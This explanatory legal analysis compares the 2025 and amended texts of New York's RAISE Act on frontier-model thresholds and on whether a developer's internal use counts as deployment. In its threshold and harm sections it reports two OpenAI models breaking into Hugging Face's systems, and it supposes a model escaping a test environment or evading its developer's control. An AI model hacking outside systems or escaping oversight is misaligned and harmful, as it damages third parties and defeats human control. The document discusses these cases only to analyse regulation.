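# Internal use of frontier AI models under New York's RAISE Act, before and after its amendments

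## The Act's two texts and how one replaced the other

The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) is a New York State law on the largest artificial intelligence models and the companies that train them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version ("the 2025 text") on 19 December 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would soon rewrite it. On 27 March 2026 she signed the rewrite ("the amended text"), which closely follows a California statute and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The two texts differ on many points, including what a company must do while it uses a powerful model only internally.

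### Frontier models and their use before release

A frontier model is, loosely, one of the most capable AI models of its time. Both texts start from a threshold of more than 10^26 (a hundred million billion billion) arithmetic operations used in training, with some further tests that differ between them. To train a model, a company runs vast quantities of text and other data through it and adjusts its numerical parameters, or weights, until the outputs improve. The operations are the additions and multiplications this process requires.

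When training ends, the company has a working model and no obligation to sell access to it at once. It may delay release to run safety tests, train the model further, or secure enough computing capacity to serve customers. It may also have a commercial reason to wait, since a tool that speeds up research is worth more while rivals cannot rent it. During the delay, which can last months, programmers can have the model write and check code, and researchers can have it plan experiments, analyse results and prepare training material for its successor. Neither New York text defines "internal use", but the amended text was plainly written with the practice in mind. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the bill containing the amended text, refers to "unreleased model weights" and to a decision to use a model "extensively internally".

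A hypothetical model, Model M, makes the provisions easier to compare. Its developer has annual revenue of $2 billion and trains it with 3 x 10^26 operations, using $300 million of computing power. For six months, the developer's staff in New York and California use Model M for office work, coding and research on its successor. The developer then releases it to the public. Model M is large enough and its developer rich enough for either text to apply, so any difference in the result comes from the duties each text imposes.

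### From introduction to the governor's desk

According to the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), Assemblymember Alex Bores introduced the bill on 5 March 2025. Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the Senate version on 27 March. That version became the 2025 text and is available in full in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025). According to Open States' *S 6953* (2025), the Senate bill was revised on 3 and 9 June, and both houses passed the second revision, S6953-B, on 12 June.

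Those revisions still cause confusion. The bill as introduced would have required developers to hire outside auditors and would have protected employees who reported dangers. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains that both provisions were removed before the legislature voted; Bores's office thought existing labor law already covered most of the whistleblower section. Yet two law firms' summaries include provisions that had been removed. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) treats both as features of the law Hochul signed in December, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) lists the audit among the law's requirements. Neither provision is in S6953-B, so readers who rely on those summaries will think the March rewrite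 removed more than it did.

On 17 June Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, asked Hochul to veto the bill. Hedger (2025), in *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B*, objected that it would add to a patchwork of state rules and wrongly make developers liable. The bill did not formally reach the governor until 9 December, almost six months after passage. By then California had its own law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. SB 53 relies mainly on publication and reporting, and it gave Hochul a ready-made alternative.

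Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the RAISE Act's text with a nearly verbatim copy of California's SB 53, according to people who had seen the proposal and were cited in Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). MultiState writes that she reportedly threatened to veto the bill if the legislature would not accept the replacement. Talks seemed to stall as the governor treated her draft as a best offer, but the two sides eventually settled on California's wording with some New York additions.

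### A signature with a promise attached

A chapter amendment made this possible. In New York, a signed bill becomes a numbered chapter of that year's laws, and a chapter amendment is a second bill that changes the chapter on terms the governor and legislative leaders settled before the signing. *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About “Chapter Amendments”* (2023), a guide by the open-government group Reinvent Albany, describes private negotiations among the governor, the leaders of both houses, the sponsors and their staffs. The changes may correct a wrong cross-reference or reverse the bill's purpose. Hochul uses chapter amendments often. New York Focus' *Here's Every Bill That Kathy Hochul Vetoed in 2025* (2025) counted 228 bills that she had vetoed or negotiated amendments to that year, out of 856 that the legislature passed.

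Reinvent Albany calls the political promise to amend a signed bill a handshake that does not legally bind anyone, though the group knew of no chapter amendment that had failed. The signature has full legal effect. Hani Sarji, a New York lawyer, writes in *What is a chapter amendment in New York* that the first bill "remains fully operative law" until the second becomes law. So although the parties agreed on the RAISE amendments in December 2025, the law of New York on 20 December was, at least on paper, the text the legislature had passed in June, which had not yet taken effect.

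Hochul gave her reasons in an approval memorandum, the note a governor may attach to a signed bill. She objected that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", in the passage that Berman and Oberfield (2025) quote in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*. The memorandum then set out what the legislature had agreed to:

- developers would publish AI frameworks built on standardized criteria;
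- they would report critical safety incidents within 72 hours;
- a developer reporting on a model that an unaffiliated party had modified could describe the limits of its own knowledge;
- a new state office would receive the reports.

"On the basis of this agreement," Hochul concluded, "I am pleased to sign this bill."

Her objection has some merit, since the 2025 text relies on broad standards such as "reasonable protections" and "unreasonable risk", while the amended text lists ten subjects that a large company's published framework must cover in detail. But a lack of specificity does not explain why the maximum penalties fell to a tenth of their former level, or why the ban on deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk disappeared. Berman and Oberfield attribute the changes to pressure from technology companies. The SB 53 draft is consistent with that, since it offered those companies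 one set of rules in two large states. The memorandum also does not fully match the statute that followed, as its sentence about models modified by outsiders has no direct counterpart in the amended text's reporting section.

### What each side took from the bargain

The sponsors won back several points from Governor Hochul's draft. She had proposed giving developers 15 days to report an incident, as California does, and requiring a report only if the incident had definitely occurred. The final terms set a 72-hour deadline and also cover incidents that a developer reasonably believes have happened, according to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). Safety plans must describe "in detail" how a company "handles" risks, whereas the California wording is "approaches". The sponsors also obtained an office in the Department of Financial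 Services that can make rules and is funded by fees on companies. The maximum fine for repeat violations is $3 million, whereas Hochul reportedly wanted a flat $1 million.

The sponsors gave up two central parts of the June bill, the ban on unsafe deployment and the use of computing cost to decide which companies carry the main duties. Revenue replaced computing cost as the test. The sponsors still presented the result as a victory. Gounardes told City & State New York that "we have passed now the strongest law in the country", and Bores said the deal proved that California's SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety". Hochul wrote on X that New York was "setting the national standard for strong, sensible AI regulation". Industry liked the deal for nearly the opposite reason. Tech:NYC's *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025), from an association of New York technology companies,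 welcomed it as a step away from patchwork policy because it brought the state largely into line with California.

The passages of the memorandum quoted above do not mention internal use. Neither does the sponsors' own announcement, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), which lists where New York goes beyond California. Yet the bargain changed the position of Model M's developer during its six months of in-house use. The 2025 text counted a company's own use of a model as deploying it, with exceptions. Under the amended text, deploying means only making a model available to a third party, and separate provisions cover internal use. Cooley traces the most distinctive of these, a periodic summary of internal-use risks for the state, to SB 53. The change seems to have come in with the borrowed text, and there is no public sign that either side bargained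 over it.

### The amending bill and eight days in March

The legislature passed the amendments it had promised, but slightly late. Lawmakers introduced the amending bill in the Assembly as A9449 on 6 January 2026 and its companion, S8828, in the Senate two days later. The Senate passed S8828 on 28 January and the Assembly passed it on 11 March, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). The bill reached Hochul on 20 March, and she signed it on 27 March as chapter 96 of the laws of 2026.

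The delay mattered because the last line of the 2025 text said the act would take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law. Counted from 19 December, that day was 19 March 2026, and the bill to postpone the effective date had not yet reached the governor.

Section 2 of S8828 repeals all of Article 44-B of the General Business Law, which the 2025 text created, and replaces it with a new Article 44-B. Section 3 changes the 2025 act's effective date from "the ninetieth day" to 1 January 2027. Section 5 makes the bill effective immediately, except that the repeal and the new article take effect only when the 2025 act does. So only the change of date took effect on 27 March. The old article and its repeal will both take effect on 1 January 2027, so only the amended text will apply from that day.

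On the wording, the 2025 text was in force for the remaining eight days, 19 to 26 March, because its effective date had arrived and no enacted law had yet moved it. No court or agency has confirmed this reading, but it follows from the ordinary rule on chapter amendments. Lawyers have treated another New York statute the same way. When Hochul signed amendments to the Trapped at Work Act, which restricts agreements that make workers repay their employer, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Governor Hochul Signs Amended Trapped at Work Act* (2026) told employers that they were "once again permitted" to use several kinds of agreement. That phrase makes sense only if the original law had bound employers until it was amended.

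Observers disagreed from the start about when the RAISE Act would take effect. Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Signs AI Curbs Bill Opposed by Tech Industry* (2025) reported a date of January 2027 on the day of the signing, evidently based on the terms of the deal. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) relied on the signed text and told clients to expect the original duties, and the original penalties of up to $10 million and $30 million, on 19 March. *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), an entry in the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, lists the law as entering into force on 19 March "with grace period", but describes the duties in the amended text, which Hochul had not yet signed. S8828 sets a later effective date and contains no grace period.

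It is unclear in principle whether the attorney general could still sue over something a developer did or failed to do in that week, because S8828 neither backdates the postponement to 19 March nor expressly preserves penalties from before it. In practice the risk looks slight, since the state would have to enforce, for those eight days, a text that the governor and both houses had already agreed to discard. Law firm summaries published after the second signing, including Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), give 1 January 2027 as the effective date and do not mention the gap.

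If Model M's six months of in-house use run from October 2026 to the end of March 2027, its developer has no obligations under the RAISE Act for the first three months and is subject to the amended text for the last three. The developer's California staff work under SB 53 for all six months, since that law took effect on 1 January 2026.

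## Which models, companies and risks the Act covers

In both versions of the Act, coverage depends on how much computation went into training a model and how much money its developer spent or earned, not on what the model can do. A company that keeps a model in-house therefore has to calculate these amounts to know whether it has any duties.

### Operations and cost

The June 2025 bill, as printed by the New York State Senate, defined a frontier model as one whose training took both more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million worth of computing. The developer estimated the cost from average published prices for cloud computing in the United States at the start of training, and counted only the "final training run", not abandoned runs or small trials. The Senate's March 2025 print counted all the computing "used in training a model".

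Model M, trained with 3 x 10^26 operations at a cost of $300 million, easily meets both conditions in the 2025 text. Its developer paid $1 million for every 10^24 operations, and at that price the two conditions coincide, because 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million. As computing gets cheaper, a model can meet the operations condition but not the cost condition. At half the price, for example, a run of 1.5 x 10^26 operations costs $75 million, so the 2025 text would not cover the model.

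The amended text has no cost condition. *Section 1420. Definitions* (New York State Senate, 2026) defines a frontier model as a "foundation model" whose training took more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model learns from a broad data set, produces general output and can adapt to a wide range of tasks. The 2025 text covered any AI model that met its compute and cost thresholds, even one built for a single task. Suppose a company spent 2 x 10^26 operations and $200 million on a model that only designs proteins, for use in its own laboratories. That would have been a frontier model under the 2025 text, but the company now has a good argument that it is not one, because the model's output is not general.

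The amended text also counts operations from both the original run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies later. Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and the training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. A model can therefore cross the threshold while the developer's staff are already using it. Suppose the developer uses 8 x 10^25 operations on the original run, gives the model to its programmers, and adds 3 x 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning over the next four months. The total of 1.1 x 10^26 puts the model over the threshold, and nobody outside the company would notice. The 2025 text had no rule for adding up stages, and "final training run" could have meant a single run. On that reading, the Act would not have covered this model,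 because the two stages would have cost $80 million and $30 million at Model M's price.

### Small models made from large ones

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller, cheaper model on a larger model's outputs until the smaller one performs nearly as well. Under the 2025 text, the smaller model was also a frontier model, however few operations its training took, if the larger model met the 10^26-operation and $100 million tests and the distillation cost more than $5 million in computing.

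Suppose Model M's developer distils it into Model D, a faster model for everyday coding in-house, using 8 x 10^24 operations at a cost of $8 million. Model D was a frontier model under the 2025 text because it cost more than $5 million. The amended text has no distillation route, so Model D would need more than twelve times as much computation to qualify. At the same price per operation, a distilled model trained with between 5 x 10^24 and 10^26 operations would be a frontier model under the 2025 text but not under the amended one. The developer remains covered because of Model M, but the duties that attach to frontier models no longer apply to Model D, even though the developer's staff may well use it more often than Model M.

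The distillation clause covered only models distilled from one that itself met the 10^26 and $100 million tests, so a third model distilled from Model D would probably not have been covered. The clause also applied only to "supervised learning", which arguably excluded a small model trained by reinforcement learning with Model M grading its answers. The $5 million floor was added late to the definition of a frontier model. Under the March print, any model distilled from a large one counted, regardless of cost.

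The amended text may still cover some small models. If the developer makes Model D by cutting parameters out of Model M and retraining what remains, Model D is arguably Model M with "material modifications", so the original 3 x 10^26 operations would count towards it. A new model that only learns from Model M's outputs has a separate training history. No court or agency has ruled on the distinction.

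### What the company spent and what it earned

The 2025 text placed its duties on a "large developer", a person that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models. Anyone who had trained an undistilled frontier model met the spending test, because such a model had to cost over $100 million to count as a frontier model. The test made a difference only for companies that distilled other people's models. A company that spent $20 million distilling a rival's frontier model had a frontier model, but it did not become a large developer until its total spending on computing to train frontier models passed $100 million.

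Under the amended text, anyone who trains a frontier model is a "frontier developer", and the most extensive duties apply to a "large frontier developer", whose gross revenue exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year. That figure includes the revenue of affiliates, which are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share its owner. The idea of a revenue threshold came from California, where amendments to SB 53 added one, initially $100 million, to avoid over-burdening smaller startups, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. A later Assembly analysis lists a higher revenue threshold among several changes that narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns.

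Revenue is a poor measure of what a company does in-house. A laboratory might live on investors' money, train a model with 5 x 10^26 operations for $500 million, and use it only for its own research. It would have been a large developer under the 2025 text. Under the amended text it is a frontier developer with lighter duties, and it remains one as long as it sells little, unless a company with enough revenue controls it. A large investment without control does not change this. Concern for small startups does not explain this result well, since a company that can pay $500 million for a training run can afford to write a safety plan.

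### When a model in training becomes a frontier model

Suppose Model M trains at a steady rate for 90 days and passes 10^26 operations on day 30. Under the 2025 text, a frontier model was one "trained using" more than that number of operations, and a large developer was a person that "has trained" one. On the most likely reading, Model M becomes a frontier model and its developer a large developer on day 30, when the cost of training, at Model M's price, also passes $100 million. A developer could argue for day 90 instead, because nobody has trained a model until the training ends.

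A company with no earlier frontier model therefore had no duties in the first weeks. The March print required anyone who set out to train a model that would make them a large developer to write and publish a shortened safety and security protocol, the plan against critical harm, before training began. The June print does not include this requirement.

The amended text partly restores the idea. It defines a frontier developer as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model and has used, "or intends to use", the necessary computing power. California's SB 53 also refers to initiating training, according to the National Law Review's summary. Model M's developer is therefore a frontier developer from day 1, because it intends to use that much computing power.

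The status of the model itself is less clear. The definition of a frontier model uses the past tense, "was trained", which again suggests day 30. But the developer definition refers to initiating the training of a frontier model, which makes better sense if Model M counts from day 1 than if it becomes a frontier model only a third of the way through training. Nobody with authority has chosen between these readings. The choice would matter if someone stole the weights on day 20, or if staff began to use a saved copy of the partly trained model.

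### Anthropic's disclosure about its own models

On 4 December 2026, four weeks before the amended text takes effect, Jared Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. The amended text counts later stages of training. Kaplan's figure also includes reinforcement learning and other later training, as Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish confirmed, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

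The disclosure probably changes nothing for Anthropic as a company. One model above 10^26 operations is enough to make it a frontier developer, and the word "most" suggests that it has some. Its revenue is also far above $500 million. Vladimir Nesov, in a reply to backslashN, guesses that the Fable and Mythos models exceed the threshold and that several versions of Opus, a cheaper line, do not.

It changes a lot for individual models. A Claude model below the threshold is not a frontier model under the amended text, even if it is among the most capable in the world. The 2025 text would not have covered most of these models either, though its distillation clause might have covered some. Nesov speculates that one of the Opus models was partly distilled from a larger Mythos model. If so, and the distillation cost over $5 million, that Opus model is a real counterpart to Model D.

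The spending test in the 2025 text counted only money spent on the final training runs of frontier models. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or more than $100 million a day. A company that kept every run under 10^26 operations could spend at that rate for years without meeting the test, because its counted total would be zero.

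Kaplan's figure concerns released models. The charts he published with it also show three models that Anthropic has kept in-house, dated August, September and November 2026, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. The November model scores well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. Anthropic's statement about released models doesn't give the number of operations these three took, so an outsider cannot tell whether the amended text will cover them. AI companies usually keep such numbers secret, and Anthropic says outsiders have tended to overestimate its own, so the developer may be the only party able to apply the test to an unreleased model.

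IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports McCandlish's conclusion for regulators that a threshold of 10^26 operations misses some capable models. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers, although the change might affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. Even the lower threshold would miss Model D, which used 8 x 10^24 operations.

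McCandlish also argued that relying on the compute threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident unregulated. In July 2026, two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A California State Assembly analysis cites a count of 17,600 hacking actions in five days. If McCandlish is right, the threshold has already excluded a serious incident involving an in-house model. But he concedes that Anthropic cannot see other developers' training figures, so his claim must rest on information about OpenAI from someone else.

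The threshold may change. According to KPMG (2026), the tasks of the New York office that administers the Act include updating its definitions as technology changes. California, whose SB 53 uses the same threshold, is considering broader rules. In November its government recommended baseline standards for all AI companies, with independent testing during training and development as well as deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

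### Critical harm and catastrophic risk

Both versions of the Act address the risk of disasters, termed "critical harm" in the 2025 text and "catastrophic risk" in the amended text. Neither applies to harms such as bad legal advice or unfair sorting of job applicants, however large the model that causes them.

| | Critical harm (2025 text) | Catastrophic risk (amended text) |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths or serious injuries | 100 or more | More than 50, in a single incident |
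| Money | At least $1 billion in damage to rights in money or property | More than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, in a single incident |
| Developer's part | Its "use, storage, or release" of the model causes or materially enables the harm | Its "development, storage, use, or deployment" of the model will materially contribute |
| Weapons | Creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | Expert-level assistance in creating or releasing one |
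| Unsupervised conduct | Any penal-law crime that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence, or soliciting or aiding one | A cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it |
| Loss of control | No separate route | The model evades the control of its developer or user |
| Exclusions | Harm by another person, unless the developer's part was substantial and the harm was foreseeable and preventable | Information publicly available elsewhere; lawful federal activity; harm in combination with other software to which the model did not materially contribute |

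The amended definition lowers the casualty threshold but counts only casualties from a "single incident", so it excludes some harm that the original covered. If a model helps four unconnected groups make chemical weapons and each group kills 30 people, the 120 deaths together could have been critical harm under the original text, provided the developer's part was substantial and the harm was foreseeable and preventable. The amended text treats them as four incidents, each below the threshold.

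The amended Act also lists fewer crimes. The 2025 wording covered reckless killing, which is manslaughter in New York, but the amended list includes murder and omits manslaughter and arson. The amended text adds loss of control, which doesn't require a crime. This is especially relevant to internal use, where a model may have access to the company's own code, servers and weights. The risk must still be one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

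Both definitions include "use", so a disaster arising from a company's in-house use of a model can qualify under either text, however "deploy" is interpreted. The amended wording makes this clearer because it lists "use" and "deployment" separately and limits deployment to making a model available to third parties.

The 2025 text and the amended text differ on training. The March 2025 print referred to a developer's "creation, use, storage, or release" of a model, and the June print left out "creation". Suppose a model still in training breaks out of a test environment and causes a billion dollars of damage. To bring this under the 2025 text, a lawyer would have had to argue that the training was a "use" of the model or that the damage came from storing its weights. Both arguments are reasonable, but the developer could have pointed to the deletion of "creation" in response. The amended text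 covers the case directly with the word "development".

### Universities and the link to New York

The 2025 text excluded accredited colleges and universities from the definition of a large developer, but only "to the extent" that they were engaging in academic research. A university that trained a frontier model for its physicists' research had no duties for that work. If its administrators then used the same model to run admissions, the exclusion would probably not have covered that use. If a university sold a model with all its intellectual property, the exclusion did not pass to the buyer, who became the large developer and took on the duties.

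The 2025 text also applied only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York ...". Suppose Model M runs on servers in Texas and the New York staff use it over the company network. The 2025 text counted a company's own use as deployment, with exceptions, so the developer would probably have deployed the model partly in New York. If researchers in the New York office had helped train it, the developer would also have developed it partly in New York, wherever the servers were. The case for "operating" is weakest because the computation happens in Texas, although the staff type their requests and read the answers in New York. No court has tested these readings. A company that kept both the staff and the servers for an unreleased model out of New York would have been outside the 2025 text until release.

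The link to New York is weaker if "deployed" has its amended meaning, which excludes in-house use. A New York office that helped build Model M still satisfies the phrase. If the office only uses the model, over a connection to Texas, the link depends on the word "operating".

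## Whether in-house use counts as deployment

The main duties in the 2025 text applied to a large developer that deployed a frontier model, so a company that used Model M only in-house had to work out whether an exception covered that use. The limits of those exceptions are hard to determine. Under the amended text, the hard cases are affiliates, contractors and other recipients who might be third parties.

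### "To use a frontier model"

Under S6953-B, in the New York State Senate's print, a company deployed a model if it used the model or made it "foreseeably available to one or more third parties" for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. The first part of this definition did not mention third parties or restrict who benefited from the use or where it happened.

A developer that wanted to limit the definition to outside release would need a narrower meaning for "use". The best candidate is running a model on outsiders' material without giving them access to the model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) quotes Elon Musk's plan to have Grok read every post and watch every video, more than 100 million a day, to match users with content. In that role the model affects people who cannot query or copy it. "Use" covers such a service, and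 "available" might not. But nothing in the definition limits "use" to such services. The definition of critical harm also lists a developer's "use, storage, or release" of a model separately, which suggests that the drafters did not think of use as a kind of release.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the governance of internal deployment, makes the general argument for the wider reading. It collects American laws and bills, including Colorado's AI Act, that define "deploy" simply as using an AI system. It concludes that one could reasonably read them to include internal use because they contain no restriction to external or public use, but adds that it is only assessing what such language could support in theory. The same argument applies to New York's wording. A developer could cite several federal bills quoted in the primer, which refer expressly to operating a system "for internal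 use", as proof that drafters who want to regulate internal use say so. But "use" without a qualifier is broader than "internal use" and so can include it.

The 2025 definition also set no minimum amount of use. Kwon and Casper observe that a developer may move gradually from experimenting with an internal model to relying on it daily, with no moment that clearly counts as deployment. Under the 2025 text, however, deployment occurred at the first use outside an exception. Read literally, the definition would have treated Model M as deployed once one employee had it draft one letter to the landlord. A court might have refused to go that far, but a whole staff using the model for six months of office work is not a marginal case. Model M's developer would have deployed it at the start of those six months, long before the public release.

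### How the exception grew wider

The definition made an exception for training or developing "the frontier model", evaluating it "or other frontier models", and complying with federal or state laws. The exception came after both meanings of "deploy" and was set off by a comma, so it most naturally applied to both in-house use and outside access.

The New York State Senate's March 2025 print excluded activities for these purposes from the definition only "as reasonably necessary". The first June revision, S6953-A, replaced that phrase with "except for", and S6953-B kept the change. This removed the limit on the amount of use, so that the exclusion depended only on purpose.

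Suppose 5,000 employees do all their writing with Model M for six months, and the developer saves the transcripts to train the model further. If 200 employees could have supplied enough transcripts, the March wording would have excepted roughly 200 employees' use. Under the June wording, the developer could argue that all 5,000 employees' use was "for" training. It would lose only if a court decided that the real purpose was to get the writing done.

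The change also affected the exception for legal compliance. A company that has Model M prepare its federal tax return is using the model to comply with federal law. That use would have counted as deployment under the March print but arguably not under the June one. The exception covered only compliance with "federal or state laws", so preparing a filing under the European Union's AI Act would not have qualified.

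### Using Model M to build its successor

Suppose the developer's researchers have Model M write training code, generate data and analyse experiments for Model N, a new frontier model. Such work is already normal. Kwon and Casper quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describing Claude as "playing this very active role in designing the next Claude". Under the 2025 text, using Model M this way was deployment unless it counted as "training or developing the frontier model".

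Using Model M to build Model N was arguably deployment. The definition opens with the use of "a frontier model", and "the frontier model" in the exception refers back to that one, which is Model M. Building Model N is a separate activity. The exception for evaluation supports this reading because it extends to "other frontier models", while the exception for development does not. The drafters presumably intended this difference, since they kept it in June when they rewrote the start of the exception.

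The definition of a safety and security protocol, which a developer needed before deployment, also supports counting in-house use as deployment. The protocol had to describe tests of whether a model could "be used to create another frontier model" in a way that would increase the risk of critical harm. The drafters thus described building another model as a use of the first. If that use was not deployment, a developer could have used one model to build another before it needed a plan for testing this risk.

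On the other hand, "developing" is broad, and the exception seems designed to keep research free of duties meant for models in use. Researchers rarely work on one model at a time. The same code and experiments may serve both Model M's next version and Model N, and a rule that treated the two differently would be hard to follow. Kwon and Casper write more generally that using a model to automate research is operational use but may also be part of continuing development, and that drawing the line between them badly could burden legitimate research.

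The drafting history also somewhat supports the developer. Besides the change involving "reasonably necessary", the June revisions removed "creation" from the definition of critical harm and dropped the duty to publish a protocol before training. The legislature was evidently retreating from regulating development. The strict reading is also odd because a company could use Model M to evaluate Model N without deploying Model M, but using Model M to train Model N would count as deploying it.

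That result is easier to defend than it looks, because evaluation finds dangers and legislators had good reason to restrict it as little as possible. The developer's argument from purpose also has to overcome a clear difference in wording between two adjacent phrases. For a successor trained from scratch, the argument that the use counts as deployment is stronger than the argument that it doesn't.

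The answer changes if the company makes Model N by continuing to train a copy of Model M's weights. The company is then arguably still developing Model M under a new name. The answer could therefore differ for two laboratories that use their models for identical work, because of how each began its next training run.

The EU's AI Act has a partly comparable exemption for AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Kwon and Casper argue that speeding up commercial model development should not qualify, because that research is aimed at a product. New York's exception did not distinguish science from commerce, so their reasoning does not directly apply to it. But both laws involve a similar distinction between research on a model and the use of a model to do other research.

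No court or agency has decided the question for New York, and the amended text removes it for in-house work from 1 January 2027. The successor question would have affected the outcome only for a laboratory that kept Model M strictly for research. A developer whose staff used the model for office work had already deployed it, whatever its researchers were doing.

### From office letters to safety tests

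Under the 2025 text, using a model for office work counted as deployment unless the developer was genuinely testing the model. If 200 employees try Model M on letters and spreadsheets for two weeks and report its mistakes, they are evaluating it. If they keep using it because it saves them time, the developer will find it much harder to claim the testing exception, even if they still occasionally report mistakes.

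Coding for products falls outside the exception too. A programmer who has Model M write a billing system is not developing Model M. Using Model M to write the mobile app through which the company will later sell access to it probably isn't development either, since the app is a product built around the model and not part of its training. But using Model M to write code that schedules its own next round of training would have been exempt.

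Whether generating synthetic data, which is training material produced by a model, counts as deployment depends on which model is trained on it. Suppose Model M generates a million worked mathematics problems. If the company trains Model M on them, it is developing Model M. If it trains Model N on them, the answer depends on the successor question. If it uses them for both, the 2025 text provided no rule, because it did not specify whether an excepted purpose had to be the only one or the main one. Distillation raises the same problem. When Model M's outputs train the smaller Model D, the company is training a different frontier model, and on the stricter reading it was deploying Model M.

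Now suppose Model M designs and runs 500 small training runs overnight to compare methods, each using far fewer than 10^26 operations. The small models are not frontier models, so this use is not evaluation of "other frontier models". It would have been exempt if the company wanted the results for Model M's own training. If the company wanted them for Model N, its case for an exemption would have been even weaker than if Model M had written Model N's training code, because the experiments are one step further from "developing the frontier model".

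Safety evaluation had the clearest exemption. Model M could attack its own safeguards or grade Model N's answers to dangerous questions without this counting as deployment. But the exemption covered only evaluations of frontier models, which was narrower than its apparent purpose. It did not apply if Model M tested a small customer-service chatbot that cost $1 million to train. Early tests of Model N were also in doubt, because Model N was arguably not a frontier model until its training passed 10^26 operations. It is hard to imagine an attorney general suing over either, and writing "other models" instead of "other frontier models" would have avoided the problem.

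### What commentators made of the 2025 wording

Several people who wrote about the bill took "deploy" in its everyday sense of release. In *rtfb the raise act*, a detailed reading posted on LessWrong after the legislature passed the bill, Zvi explains deploying as "meaning externally, as in giving a third party access". The bill's definition does not support that reading, and Zvi does not discuss its words "to use". In *The State of State AI Law*, Phillips-Robins and Singer (2025) wrote that the RAISE Act would bar "model releases" that posed certain risks. They mentioned internally deployed models only when discussing California's SB 53, which at that stage would have required companies to publish risk assessments for such models.

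Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy organisation, sets the two laws' definitions of deployment side by side and includes New York's reference to using a model. Yet Gluck writes that the RAISE Act "does not specify 'internal use' requirements". This is literally accurate, since no provision of the 2025 text used that phrase, but it overlooks that the definition made a developer's own use subject to the same general duties as a public release.

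A developer could have cited these readings as evidence that the word was ambiguous. The evidence would have been weak, because none of the readings explains what "to use a frontier model" would mean if it excluded a company using its own model.

### The amended definition

The amended text, in the New York State Senate's version of section 1420, limits "deploy" to making a model available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. It excludes access given "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model".

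| | March 2025 print | 2025 text | Amended text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own use | Deployment, with exceptions | Deployment, with exceptions | Not deployment |
| Access for outsiders | Deployment if "foreseeably available", with exceptions | Same | Deployment if "available", with exceptions |
| Test for an exception | Reasonably necessary for the purpose | For the purpose | Primary purpose |
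| Developing a model | Excepted for the same model | Same | Same |
| Evaluating a model | Excepted for the same model and other frontier models | Same | Excepted for the same model only |
| Complying with federal or state law | Excepted | Excepted | No exception |

Other provisions confirm that in-house use is no longer deployment. In the amending bill, New York State Senate S8828, the section on frontier AI frameworks refers to a decision "to deploy a frontier model or use it extensively internally". The registration section lists developing, deploying and operating a model separately. This wording would make little sense if deploying already included the developer's own use. Model M's developer therefore does not deploy it during the six months of office work, coding and research, if only its own staff have access. Building Model N in-house doesn't change this. Musk's kind of content-matching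 service probably isn't deployment either if users receive only its results and cannot access the model, even though it may affect millions of outsiders.

The definition comes from California. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) gives the same main clause, including the phrase "combination with other software". The committee's summary omits the exception for developing or evaluating the model, but Gluck's comparison and the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) both include it. A California ruling on who is a third party would not bind a New York court, but a court interpreting nearly identical words would probably want to know about it.

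Kwon and Casper reported in January 2026 that both SB 53 and the RAISE Act define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. The New York provisions they describe match the amending bill, which the legislature had not yet passed. They say the RAISE Act became law in December 2025, but the definition in the text Hochul signed that month still included a developer's own use, so their analysis is correct only for the amended text.

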